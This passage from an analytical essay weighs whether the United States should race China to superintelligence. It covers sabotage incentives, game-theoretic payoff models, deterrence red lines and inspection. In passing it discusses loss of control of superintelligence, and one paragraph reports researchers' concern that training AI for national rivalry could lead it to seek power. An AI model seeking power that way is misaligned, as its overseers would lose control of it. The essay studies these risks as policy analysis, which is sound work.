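No American government has tried stopping its pursuit of superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. China would certainly keep developing AI of some kind. It has 19% youth unemployment and an ageing population, by VandeHei's account, and its leaders hope AI will raise growth. An American pause would not remove those problems. But they are reasons to build robots and useful software, which China could do without starting an intelligence recursion.

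In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He did not say that China was already racing for superintelligence. He expected the causes of that awakening to include dramatic American advances, soaring revenues and trillion-dollar clusters, so on his account American progress would help start the Chinese race. He might be right that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, but his prediction does not show that China would make the same effort if American labs held back.

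A one-sided American pause might slow China at first. Yang Jianlei complained that his country was used to "follower-style innovation" and that the main breakthroughs behind deep learning and large models had come from the West. During a pause, Chinese labs would have fewer new ideas to follow and no improved American models to imitate. But Yang also called it urgent for China to move from following to leading, and a country six months behind would soon catch up. If the American government paused alone, it would risk losing its lead without knowing what China intended.

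China might agree to stop if the United States stopped too. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In their account, Washington fears letting China catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. That fear gives Beijing a much stronger reason to refuse to stop alone than to refuse a joint halt it could verify.

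Aschenbrenner thinks such a halt would fail anyway. He argues that any government serious enough about superintelligence to sign a treaty would also see how much it could gain by breaking it, since a lead of a few months might be permanent. This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can check, and it applies to the United States as much as to China. It is also a different argument from the claim that China has already decided to race.

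### Why racing does not rule out sabotage

If the advocates are right that China is racing, the United States would take a large risk by stopping alone. But China might still sabotage or attack an American project. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war.

If China is racing, it might have more reason to attack, because sabotage could help it win as well as keep it from losing. In the earlier example, a missile strike with a 60% chance of success had an expected gain of 0.6 × 50 = 30 for a rival that thought domination 50% likely, less than the expected cost of 45. Now suppose crippling the American project would also raise China's own chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and China values winning at 100. A successful strike is then worth 50 + 30 = 80, so the expected gain is 0.6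 × 80 = 48, slightly more than the cost. Covert sabotage would still be the better choice, with an expected gain of 16 against a cost of 3.

Delaney suggests that China might not be tempted to sabotage American AI while pressing ahead with its own, because the United States would probably escalate. If China's continued development raised the chance of war after a missile strike from 30% to 40%, the expected loss would rise to 60 and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. China would also find it harder to defend sabotage as a safety measure. Other governments might sympathise with an attack on a dangerous recursion, but not if the attacker was running one of its own.

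### Following closely, or stealing the model

China has little need to attack if it expects to keep up, which Delaney reports as one of the main reasons to doubt that it would resort to sabotage. If AI improves slowly enough for China to follow, or if China can keep stealing American models deep into an intelligence recursion, the United States may never get a lead large enough for dominance.

Model weights are files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of training without paying for it. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal an automated AI researcher, use it to begin its own recursive self-improvement, and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. A spy inside an American lab also has a reason not to sabotage it, because if the sabotage exposed the spy, China would lose its chance to steal the next model.

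China would have to keep stealing models to keep up, though. If American systems doubled in ability every month while improving themselves recursively, a copy stolen three months earlier would be an eighth as capable as the newest one. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power could also leave it behind even with the same models. If it had a fifth of America's chips, it could run only about a fifth as many copies of a stolen model that does AI research.

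Distillation would help even less, because it works on models that the public can use, and an American government bidding for dominance would probably keep its best systems secret. The gap could look small for years and then widen just as the bid began.

Advocates who want better security face a problem, because China may depend on theft to keep up, and blocking theft could give it a reason to launch a missile strike. Suppose that China thinks it has a 90% chance of being dominated if it cannot steal American models, and a 50% chance of stealing enough to keep up. Its overall chance of being dominated is then 45%. A missile strike would gain it 0.6 × 45 = 27, well below the 45 it would lose by striking. If new security cut the chance of successful theft to 10%, the chance of being dominated would rise to 81%, and a strike would gain about 49. The security could also leave missiles as the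 only attack worth making, as in the earlier example of hardening.

Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers all want to stop Chinese theft, and a bid for dominance could hardly work if the theft continued. But stopping it would remove one of China's best reasons to hold off on sabotage. A country that steals may also sabotage, as in the scenario that national security professionals described to the Harris brothers.

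### Which kind of race would help the advocates?

The case for American restraint and the danger of sabotage both depend on where China stands.

| China's position | If the United States alone held back | China's motive to sabotage an American bid |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading today's AI and doubtful about superintelligence | Fairly safe while the doubt lasts | Weak, but could grow quickly |
| Racing and able to keep up | China could soon take the lead | Weak, since no American lead would last |
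| Racing and falling behind | China would need longer to catch up | Strong |

The United States can achieve AI dominance only by leaving China behind, which gives China its strongest motive to attack. If China can keep up, one-sided restraint is risky and China has no need for sabotage. That seems to help the dominance advocates' case, but the United States cannot dominate a country that keeps up with it.

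A bid would be safest if Chinese leaders underestimated what was coming, either because they doubted that superintelligence was possible or because they were confident they could follow. Advocates who say Beijing is already racing for superintelligence can't count on that doubt, and the confidence would have to last while the gap widened. AEI's *China's AI strategy* quotes a remark at a panel discussion that Xi might already find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". If the gap grows from six months to nine, his advisers will find it harder to tell him China is only a little behind.

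## Does restraint hand AI dominance to an authoritarian state?

Many people who dislike the idea of American dominance fear Chinese dominance more. Advocates appeal to that fear when they argue that if the United States holds back, China will reach superintelligence first and nobody will be able to undo the result. If they are right, a bid for dominance could be worth making even at some risk of sabotage.

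### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

- A country that leads in superintelligence by a year or more will have a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
- An authoritarian government with that advantage could make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad.
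- If democracies hold back, such a government will probably get there first.
- A treaty would not prevent this, because each side could gain too much by cheating.
- Democracies must therefore get there first, and by a comfortable margin.

Aschenbrenner supports the military claim with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

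Aschenbrenner fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who could turn against them, and no dictatorship has lasted for ever. Robot forces could obey one leader perfectly, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, American or otherwise, and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone.

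The military claim is the most doubtful. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues that superintelligence would not neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no single advance may be enough for dominance, so the leader might have to be many advances ahead. In that case, a democracy that came second by a few months would be worse off but not at China's mercy.

Advocates cannot easily give up the claim, though, because without a decisive advantage there is no authoritarian dominance to fear. But if superintelligence would let China overpower the United States, it would give the United States the same advantage, which is why China might sabotage an American project.

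### What a healthy lead would buy

Aschenbrenner also presents the lead as a safety measure. He expects that the leading country may have to pause for about six months during an intelligence recursion, or move much of its computing to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A country two years ahead could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause.

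This is a good argument for having a two-year lead, but the United States does not have one. Recent estimates put China six to nine months behind, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead. If Chinese sabotage delayed the project by another six months, the pause and the sabotage together would cut a two-year lead to one year and turn a nine-month lead into a three-month deficit.

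A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which achieve little if the developer cannot stop development when a model fails one. Racing makes it harder to stop, and doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models.

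An advocate can reply that a country far ahead of its rivals is under less pressure, which seems right. But a government that had justified an enormous programme by telling voters that every month counted would find it awkward to give up six months.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He hopes this would prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but it could work only if China believed the offer and had not already resorted to sabotage before it came.

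### Where Amodei differs

Amodei reached a similar position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his call for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet collapse, when America had no equal.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how to persuade them to stop, because nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. According to Semafor, Amodei wants democracies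 to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, with the help of chip export controls, safety research and transparency rules.

He worries more than Aschenbrenner about what democracies would do with the technology. The Decoder reports his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names four tools that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making the harder cases for democracies, mainly because these uses could leave too few "fingers on the button".

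These limits would protect Americans more than they would reassure Beijing. Amodei also favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" (quoted in The Decoder), which a Chinese official could read as a plan to overthrow the Communist Party. Not everyone accepts that he is a moderate, and thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* refers to Anthropic's "commitment to racing to superintelligence".

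Amodei's case against a halt depends on there being no way to enforce one. Someone who shares his fear of autocracy could still favour a halt if China could be made to keep to it.

### What the deterrence side answers

Supporters of MAIM say the United States could show restraint without handing AI dominance to China, because it would keep the means to wreck a Chinese project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the result as a slowdown on both sides.

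China and the United States could also keep competing. Hendrycks and Khoja aim the threat mainly at an intelligence recursion, so both countries would be free to sell AI products, build chip factories and modernise their armed forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urged the United States to make more AI chips at home and bring AI into its military. If it followed their advice, the United States could stay ahead of China in most respects.

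This answer works only if the United States could stop a Chinese project. Advocates of dominance also argue that fear of nuclear war and well-protected computing would keep China from sabotaging an American project. If so, the same obstacles might keep the United States from sabotaging a Chinese one. MAIM could not then restrain China, and the fear of authoritarian dominance would be justified. If sabotage does work, it can restrain China, but it also threatens the American bid. An advocate could reply that the United States is better than China at both sabotage and defence. That may be true, but it would also make the United States better at enforcing restraint.

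Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have their own doubts about MAIM. They expect better chips and algorithms to make huge data centres less necessary, so sabotage might only slow AI for a while. A long standoff could also make AI more dangerous, because each government would want systems that favoured it and worked against its enemies, and training AI for that purpose might encourage it to seek power. They leave open whether governments should adopt deterrence, but they have more confidence in cooperation.

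Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe AI. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the plan depends heavily on checking that both comply.

### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game between two countries shows what the authoritarian-dominance argument proves and leaves open. The payoffs are illustrative: winning the race safely is worth 100 to a country, shared restraint is worth 60 to each, falling behind is worth 0, and a catastrophe such as loss of control is worth -200 to each.

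Suppose first that China holds back. If the United States races alone, with probability p of a catastrophe, it can expect

100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p

This is less than the 60 it would get from shared restraint once p is above about 13%.

Now suppose that China races. If the United States holds back, it falls behind or shares in the catastrophe, and can expect −200p. If it joins in, it has an even chance of winning, but the total risk of catastrophe rises to r, and it can expect

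50(1 − r) − 200r = 50 − 250r

Holding back is better only if r, the total risk if America races too, is above 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the risk if China races alone. If p were 15%, r would have to be above 32%, more than double.

| | Low danger (p = 5%, r = 8%) | High danger (p = 15%, r = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 85 for the racer, −10 for the other | 55 for the racer, −30 for the other |
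| Both race | 30 each | 0 each |

When the danger is low, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with a payoff of 30 when they could have had 60. When the danger is high, they face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

If t is the probability that the rival holds back, then in the high-danger case holding back is worth 60t − 30(1 − t) and racing is worth 55t. A government therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than about 86% confident that its rival will too, and one that was 80% confident would still race.

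The advocates are therefore right that, in both columns, a country does worse by holding back while its rival races than by racing too. But their argument does not show that racing is better than restraint by both countries, which gives the best joint result in both columns. To rule out mutual restraint, they have to show that nobody could enforce it.

The threat of sabotage could sustain restraint even when the danger is low. Suppose sabotage against a country that races alone succeeds with probability s and leaves it with a wrecked programme worth 10. Racing is then worth 85(1 − s) + 10s, which is less than 60 once s is above one-third. The covert sabotage in the earlier examples has a 20% chance of success, so it would not deter racing. A missile strike with a 60% chance would, though it might also start a war.

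### What published models of the race find

In the RAND study *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two identical countries would speed up. They assumed that one of the two was certain to build AGI. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

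The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. With A at 100, B at 0 and x at 20%, the gain is 30. If the loss from the extra danger is 20, both countries accelerate. If the loss is 40, both could keep to the baseline pace, provided each expected the other to do so.

In this model, a country never benefits from holding back alone, because it faces the full danger as soon as its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

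They also considered a race that takes place over many rounds, with a probability k that AGI does not arrive in any given round. In the version where each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint by both is stable if

((1 − k) / k) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is what each country earns per round when both are careful, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With a gain of 30 and a cost of 20, the second bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, being careful has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint is easier to keep up while AGI looks distant, which is a reason to agree on it early.

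Aschenbrenner also doubts treaties because he thinks a country could gain a decisive advantage by cheating on an agreement about superintelligence. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each still kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. Cheating could have been decisive if both had cut to zero, and he thinks a superintelligence agreement would be more like that. MAIM's supporters would answer that the threat of sabotage is meant for this situation, since rivals can stop a country that breaks away before it gains the advantage.

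A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), includes sabotage from the start. In his simplest game, the United States and China choose to sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. He then added "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition made the rivalry worse, although Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds could help. Cooperation became possible only when Root included growing dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. His result is uncomfortable for dominance advocates because it implies that the United States would face sabotage if it raced.

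Katzke and Futerman accept advocates' assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

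That is far below the 86% in the earlier game, mostly because Katzke and Futerman value a lone victory only a fifth as much as shared restraint, which no dominance advocate would accept. Their reason is that AI would have to improve very suddenly to overpower a nuclear rival before it could respond, and that is when developers are most likely to lose control. If they are right, the chance of catastrophe (p) rises with the value of the prize, and an advocate cannot assume both a decisive victory and a low risk.

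But they also explain why a frightened government would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will go ahead. To change their minds, an agreement or a threat would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

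Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates have in mind. Racing alone is worth 4, shared restraint 3, racing together 2 and being left behind 0. They cut the value of racing together to 1 because of the added dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They raise shared restraint to 5 because cooperation can reduce risks that neither country could deal with alone. These changes produce a trust dilemma. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but that order depends on judgements, each of which an advocate could reject. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, though they consider such certainty unrealistic.

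In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present another model, which allows one country to be ahead. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes every precaution and may still win, but more slowly. They then calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for pausing to be worthwhile.

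The formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched enemies who expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If the rival pauses, a country should pause too once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, the catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad. In the illustrative game above, a catastrophe is worth −200 and a win 100. That ratio of 2 falls between the thresholds, so the two countries would pause together but neither would pause alone.

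A large lead changes this. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds, it should pause even against a racing rival once the ratio is above about 1.4, because it would still win 62% of the time. This is close to Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. But the rival should keep racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader is careful and its rival is reckless, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A lead makes the United States safer to the extent that it wins, but it does not make China more careful.

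| Model | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Hold back if the shared danger outweighs the gain from accelerating | Race |
| Root | Sabotage, unless shared dangers grow large enough | Sabotage in the simplest game |
| Katzke and Futerman | Hold back | Race |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Hold back | Race on their numbers, though they leave the question open |
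| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | Hold back above a ratio of about 1.6 | Race below a ratio of about 8.9 |

Three of these five models come from opponents of racing, and even those models give little support to holding back alone against a rival that is sure to race.

All of them also depend on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, and cite the international AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. American attitudes have changed since then. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning. A president who believes this thinks the prize is large and the danger small, so he will act as if he were in a prisoner's dilemma even if he is not.

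### How bad would a Chinese-led order be?

The game gave falling behind a value of 0, but people disagree about that value far more than about the mathematics. Aschenbrenner points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and China's censorship and surveillance. This is strong evidence of how the Communist Party treats people under its rule, but weaker evidence of what it would do to the rest of the world, since China's aims for superintelligence remain unclear.

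If a Chinese-led order would be as bad as a catastrophe, falling behind is also worth −200, and holding back alone is never the better choice. In the high-danger case, a government would need to be 96% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 86%. If a Chinese-led order were bearable, worth 30, then 77% would be enough.

But the 13% threshold stays the same, because a country does not fall behind if both hold back or if it races alone. Someone who dreads Chinese rule should therefore insist on stronger enforcement, but has no extra reason to prefer racing alone to a restraint that China could not escape.

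Some people would accept almost any government to avoid extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this position extreme and don't rely on it. An advocate could answer that a dictatorship nobody could ever overthrow might be nearly as great a loss, and that extinction by AI is a prediction, unlike Chinese repression, which is already happening.

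Racing doesn't remove the danger of Chinese dominance either, because the United States could lose a race it started to prevent that outcome. When both countries race in the high-danger case, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each country has a 40% chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues list losing as the first of their three dangers of an AI race.

### Who would control an American superintelligence?

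Aschenbrenner's account of how a dictator could use superintelligence also applies to the United States. A robot army that never disobeys would be as useful to an American president who refused to leave office as to a Chinese dictator. Aschenbrenner recognises the temptation, and hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the Constitution.

Katzke and Futerman think this is too hopeful. If superintelligence can defeat the armed forces of other great powers, the few people who control it can also defeat everyone else in their own country. Congress and the courts could not make them obey. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their case, warns that a coup, a corrupt official or even a hack could turn the United States into an autocracy.

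They would want a superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a good soldier should. Engineers would have to build that in, and lawyers and legislators would have to agree on what it meant, but a race would make them all work quickly and in secret. Even without a secret programme, politicians struggle to keep up with AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

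The game can include this risk by lowering the value of winning. Suppose that an American victory had a 20% chance of ending democracy at home, and that this would be as bad for Americans as falling behind. Winning would then be worth 80, and shared restraint would be better than racing alone if the risk of catastrophe were above 7%. If the chance of ending democracy were 40%, winning would be worth 60, and racing alone would be worse than shared restraint whatever the risk of catastrophe.

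Advocates still have a strong argument for preferring an American victory to a Chinese one. China has no independent courts or competitive elections, so its victory would give an autocracy control of superintelligence from the start, and a 20% chance of tyranny is much better than near certainty. American democracy would still be at risk under restraint, since AI well short of superintelligence can already help a government watch its citizens. Amodei's limits on surveillance and propaganda would therefore be worth having in either case. But if the United States does bid for dominance, it would have to adopt such limits before it won, because afterwards the people they were meant to bind would decide whether to keep them.

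## Can a leading country avoid giving rivals a reason or a moment to strike?

The United States could try to keep its lead by improving its AI gradually rather than through a crash programme, so that no single advance would justify an attack. It could also promise China a tolerable future under American leadership and look for ways to make that promise believable. Delaney reports both ideas in his survey. Both try to reduce a rival's fears, so they might work even if American data centres stayed easy to attack.

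### Progress in small steps

Chinese leaders would find it hard to justify bombing a laboratory just because its newest model was slightly better than the last. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis describes how a state can exploit this by "salami slicing", or approaching a forbidden goal in steps so small that none clearly crosses the red line. He expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to grow smoothly, which would suit this approach. He was criticising MAIM, but a dominance advocate could adopt salami slicing as a strategy.

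Powell's model of the commitment problem gives the idea some support, because only a large shift in power within a single round makes a preventive war worthwhile. In the earlier example, the threshold was 25 percentage points. A 30-point shift in one round would cross it, but six five-point shifts in separate rounds would not, as long as the stronger side made a new offer each time.

But China can judge the steps by their combined effect. In the earlier example, a missile strike became worthwhile once a rival put its chance of being dominated above 75%. If that estimate began at 50% and rose by two points a month, it would pass 75% in the thirteenth month, even if nothing remarkable happened that month. Beijing would struggle to explain a strike at that point to other governments, but it would not have to explain covert sabotage.

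Small steps in research can also produce a sudden change in what AI can do. On the hardest test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model never succeeded, while a later one succeeded in every run it finished. A Chinese general who read those results might not see American progress as gradual.

### Is fully automated research a usable red line?

MAIM's supporters think rivals would have a moment to strike, because a country bidding for dominance would first have to start an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a rival state were running such a recursion with a huge fleet of AIs. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs and said a recursion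 would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and sabotage it.

The line between assisted and automated research is blurred, though. Suppose AI does a share f of a lab's research work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The lab then works 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. At 90% it works ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. Research isn't fully automated at either share, so an American lab that kept a few people to approve experiments could truthfully deny that it had begun a recursion.

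A government also cannot easily forbid the dangerous abilities and allow the rest. Abecassis points out that an AI model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model much more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. Even the lab's own engineers find all this difficult to judge, and a foreign government would have to do it through spies.

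Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line, since laws often use loose words such as "reasonable" and still change how people behave. They accept that a threat to attack over "AGI" would be too vague to work. They would start with an ambiguous line and make it clearer through regular talks.

The comparison with law is weaker than it looks. People can live with the word "reasonable" because a court decides what it means and both sides usually obey the ruling. The United States and China have no such court. A cautious American government might respond to a vague line by stopping well short of it, as MAIM's supporters hope, but an ambitious one might keep going until China attacked and then insist that it had never been near the line.

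### How much warning would a rival get?

Abecassis also doubts that a rival could act in time. Waiting until a country deploys automated researchers means reacting as late as possible, and some people think a recursion could finish before anyone outside identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja, who attribute to him a timescale of days to weeks, reply that most projections are for months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If a recursion proved too fast, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold with a wider margin of safety.

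Suppose, for illustration, that China would need two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and one to agree on a response. If the recursion took a year, China would have eight months to escalate step by step, starting with hacking and watching how the Americans responded. If it took three months, it would be over before China had agreed on a response.

The short warning that a fast recursion gives helps the leading country only if China has not anticipated it. A government that expected very little warning would not wait for proof. It might prepare attacks in advance and launch them at the first sign that a recursion was near, when its evidence was weakest. A fast recursion therefore lowers the risk of attack once it has begun but raises it in the months before.

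### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM is a useful starting point but doubts that either country can see the other clearly enough to make it work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that a government could miss a real breakthrough and do nothing while its rival became dominant, or it could attack a harmless project. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

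Chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress, though they are the easiest things to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials and many AI developers when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It had spent far less than American companies spent on their leading models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Arnold would have spies watch for signs that are harder to photograph from a satellite than a building is, including talent, energy, new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data.

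Other obstacles make both errors more likely. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, so Chinese intelligence has a lot to watch. A government that feared sabotage might spread false reports that its research was going badly. Even honest monitoring can cause trouble, because a spy checking how close a lab is to superintelligence looks much like one stealing its secrets.

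A government that wants fewer false alarms must accept more missed recursions, and vice versa. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an American lab starts a recursion. Chinese intelligence detects 80% of real recursions, but it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of its alarms will be false. If it demands stronger evidence, it might raise false alarms in only 2% of the years without a recursion, but detect only half of the real ones. The share of alarms that are false then falls to about 43%, while the share of recursions it misses rises from 20% to 50%. A government that thinks a missed recursion would end its independence will probably prefer to accept more false alarms.

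Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack out of fear and decides to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already warned that each country would watch the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", as Mazarr recalls. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but think the race to superintelligence would produce it with or without MAIM. If they are right, the difficulty of seeing into AI projects does little to help dominance advocates, because China might fail to identify the right moment to strike and strike at the wrong one.

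### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly acted on a false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the interception.

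An analyst in Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, which seems to have made the mistake look like ordinary professional work. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

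Boarding a ship is much less drastic than bombing a data centre, and American forces were already at war nearby, so they could act unusually fast. The officials also found the error in time. But a boarding party can open a container and see what is inside, whereas an attacker that bombed a data centre over a suspected recursion would destroy much of the evidence and might never learn that it had been wrong. If Chinese analysts rely on AI in the same way, they could be confident and just as mistaken about an American lab.

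Keeping people in charge is not enough to prevent this kind of mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the analyst and the officers who received the report were supervising the AI throughout. Even so, some people passed the mistake on before others caught it.

### Promises and shared benefits

A leading country could also try to make its victory less frightening to rivals, as Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is meant to do. An American president could make the deal's promise of non-interference more specific by pledging not to try to overthrow the Communist Party. That would address the Party's worst fear, but China could still lose its place as a great power.

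In the earlier example, a rival certain of being dominated would gain 60 from a missile strike and expect losses of 45. Suppose American promises, if kept, would cut the harm of domination from 100 to 40. If China fully trusted them, it would gain only 24 from a strike. Even if it thought there was a 42% chance that Washington would keep them, the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Covert sabotage is much harder to discourage, because even if China fully trusted the promises, it would gain 8 from an operation and lose 3.

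But 42% may be too much to hope for. If the United States gained a decisive advantage, China could no longer hold it to its word. American presidents also change every four or eight years, so even a sincere one cannot guarantee that the next will keep a promise. Publicly renouncing regime change would still help somewhat, because breaking that promise would embarrass the government and perhaps alienate its allies, though embarrassment would do little to restrain a country that no longer needed allies.

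Shared benefits are more believable if they arrive early. The United States could break a promise of cheap medicines and energy once it had won. If it let China have advanced chips now, it would struggle to take them back, and China would be better able to protect itself. This would address the commitment problem by making the shift in power smaller. If the extra computing power lowered China's estimate of its chance of being dominated from 100% to 70%, a missile strike would no longer be worthwhile on the earlier numbers.

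An advocate of dominance will notice that every chip that reassures China also shortens the American lead. Aschenbrenner would wait to make his offer until victory was certain, when the United States would lose less by making concessions but China would have the least reason to rely on them. Abecassis lists believable assurances about sharing benefits as a subject for further research and would combine them with threats. Combining the two seems more promising than using either alone, but he does not say how to make the assurances believable.

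### What inspection can prove

Inspectors could show that a country was not secretly running recursive self-improvement. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on a number, so the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the story as a warning for AI, because the numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared.

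Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Cloud companies and labs would keep records they could not secretly alter, and a joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask to visit when something looked wrong. Each country would get warning of what the other was doing, and both could keep developing AI.

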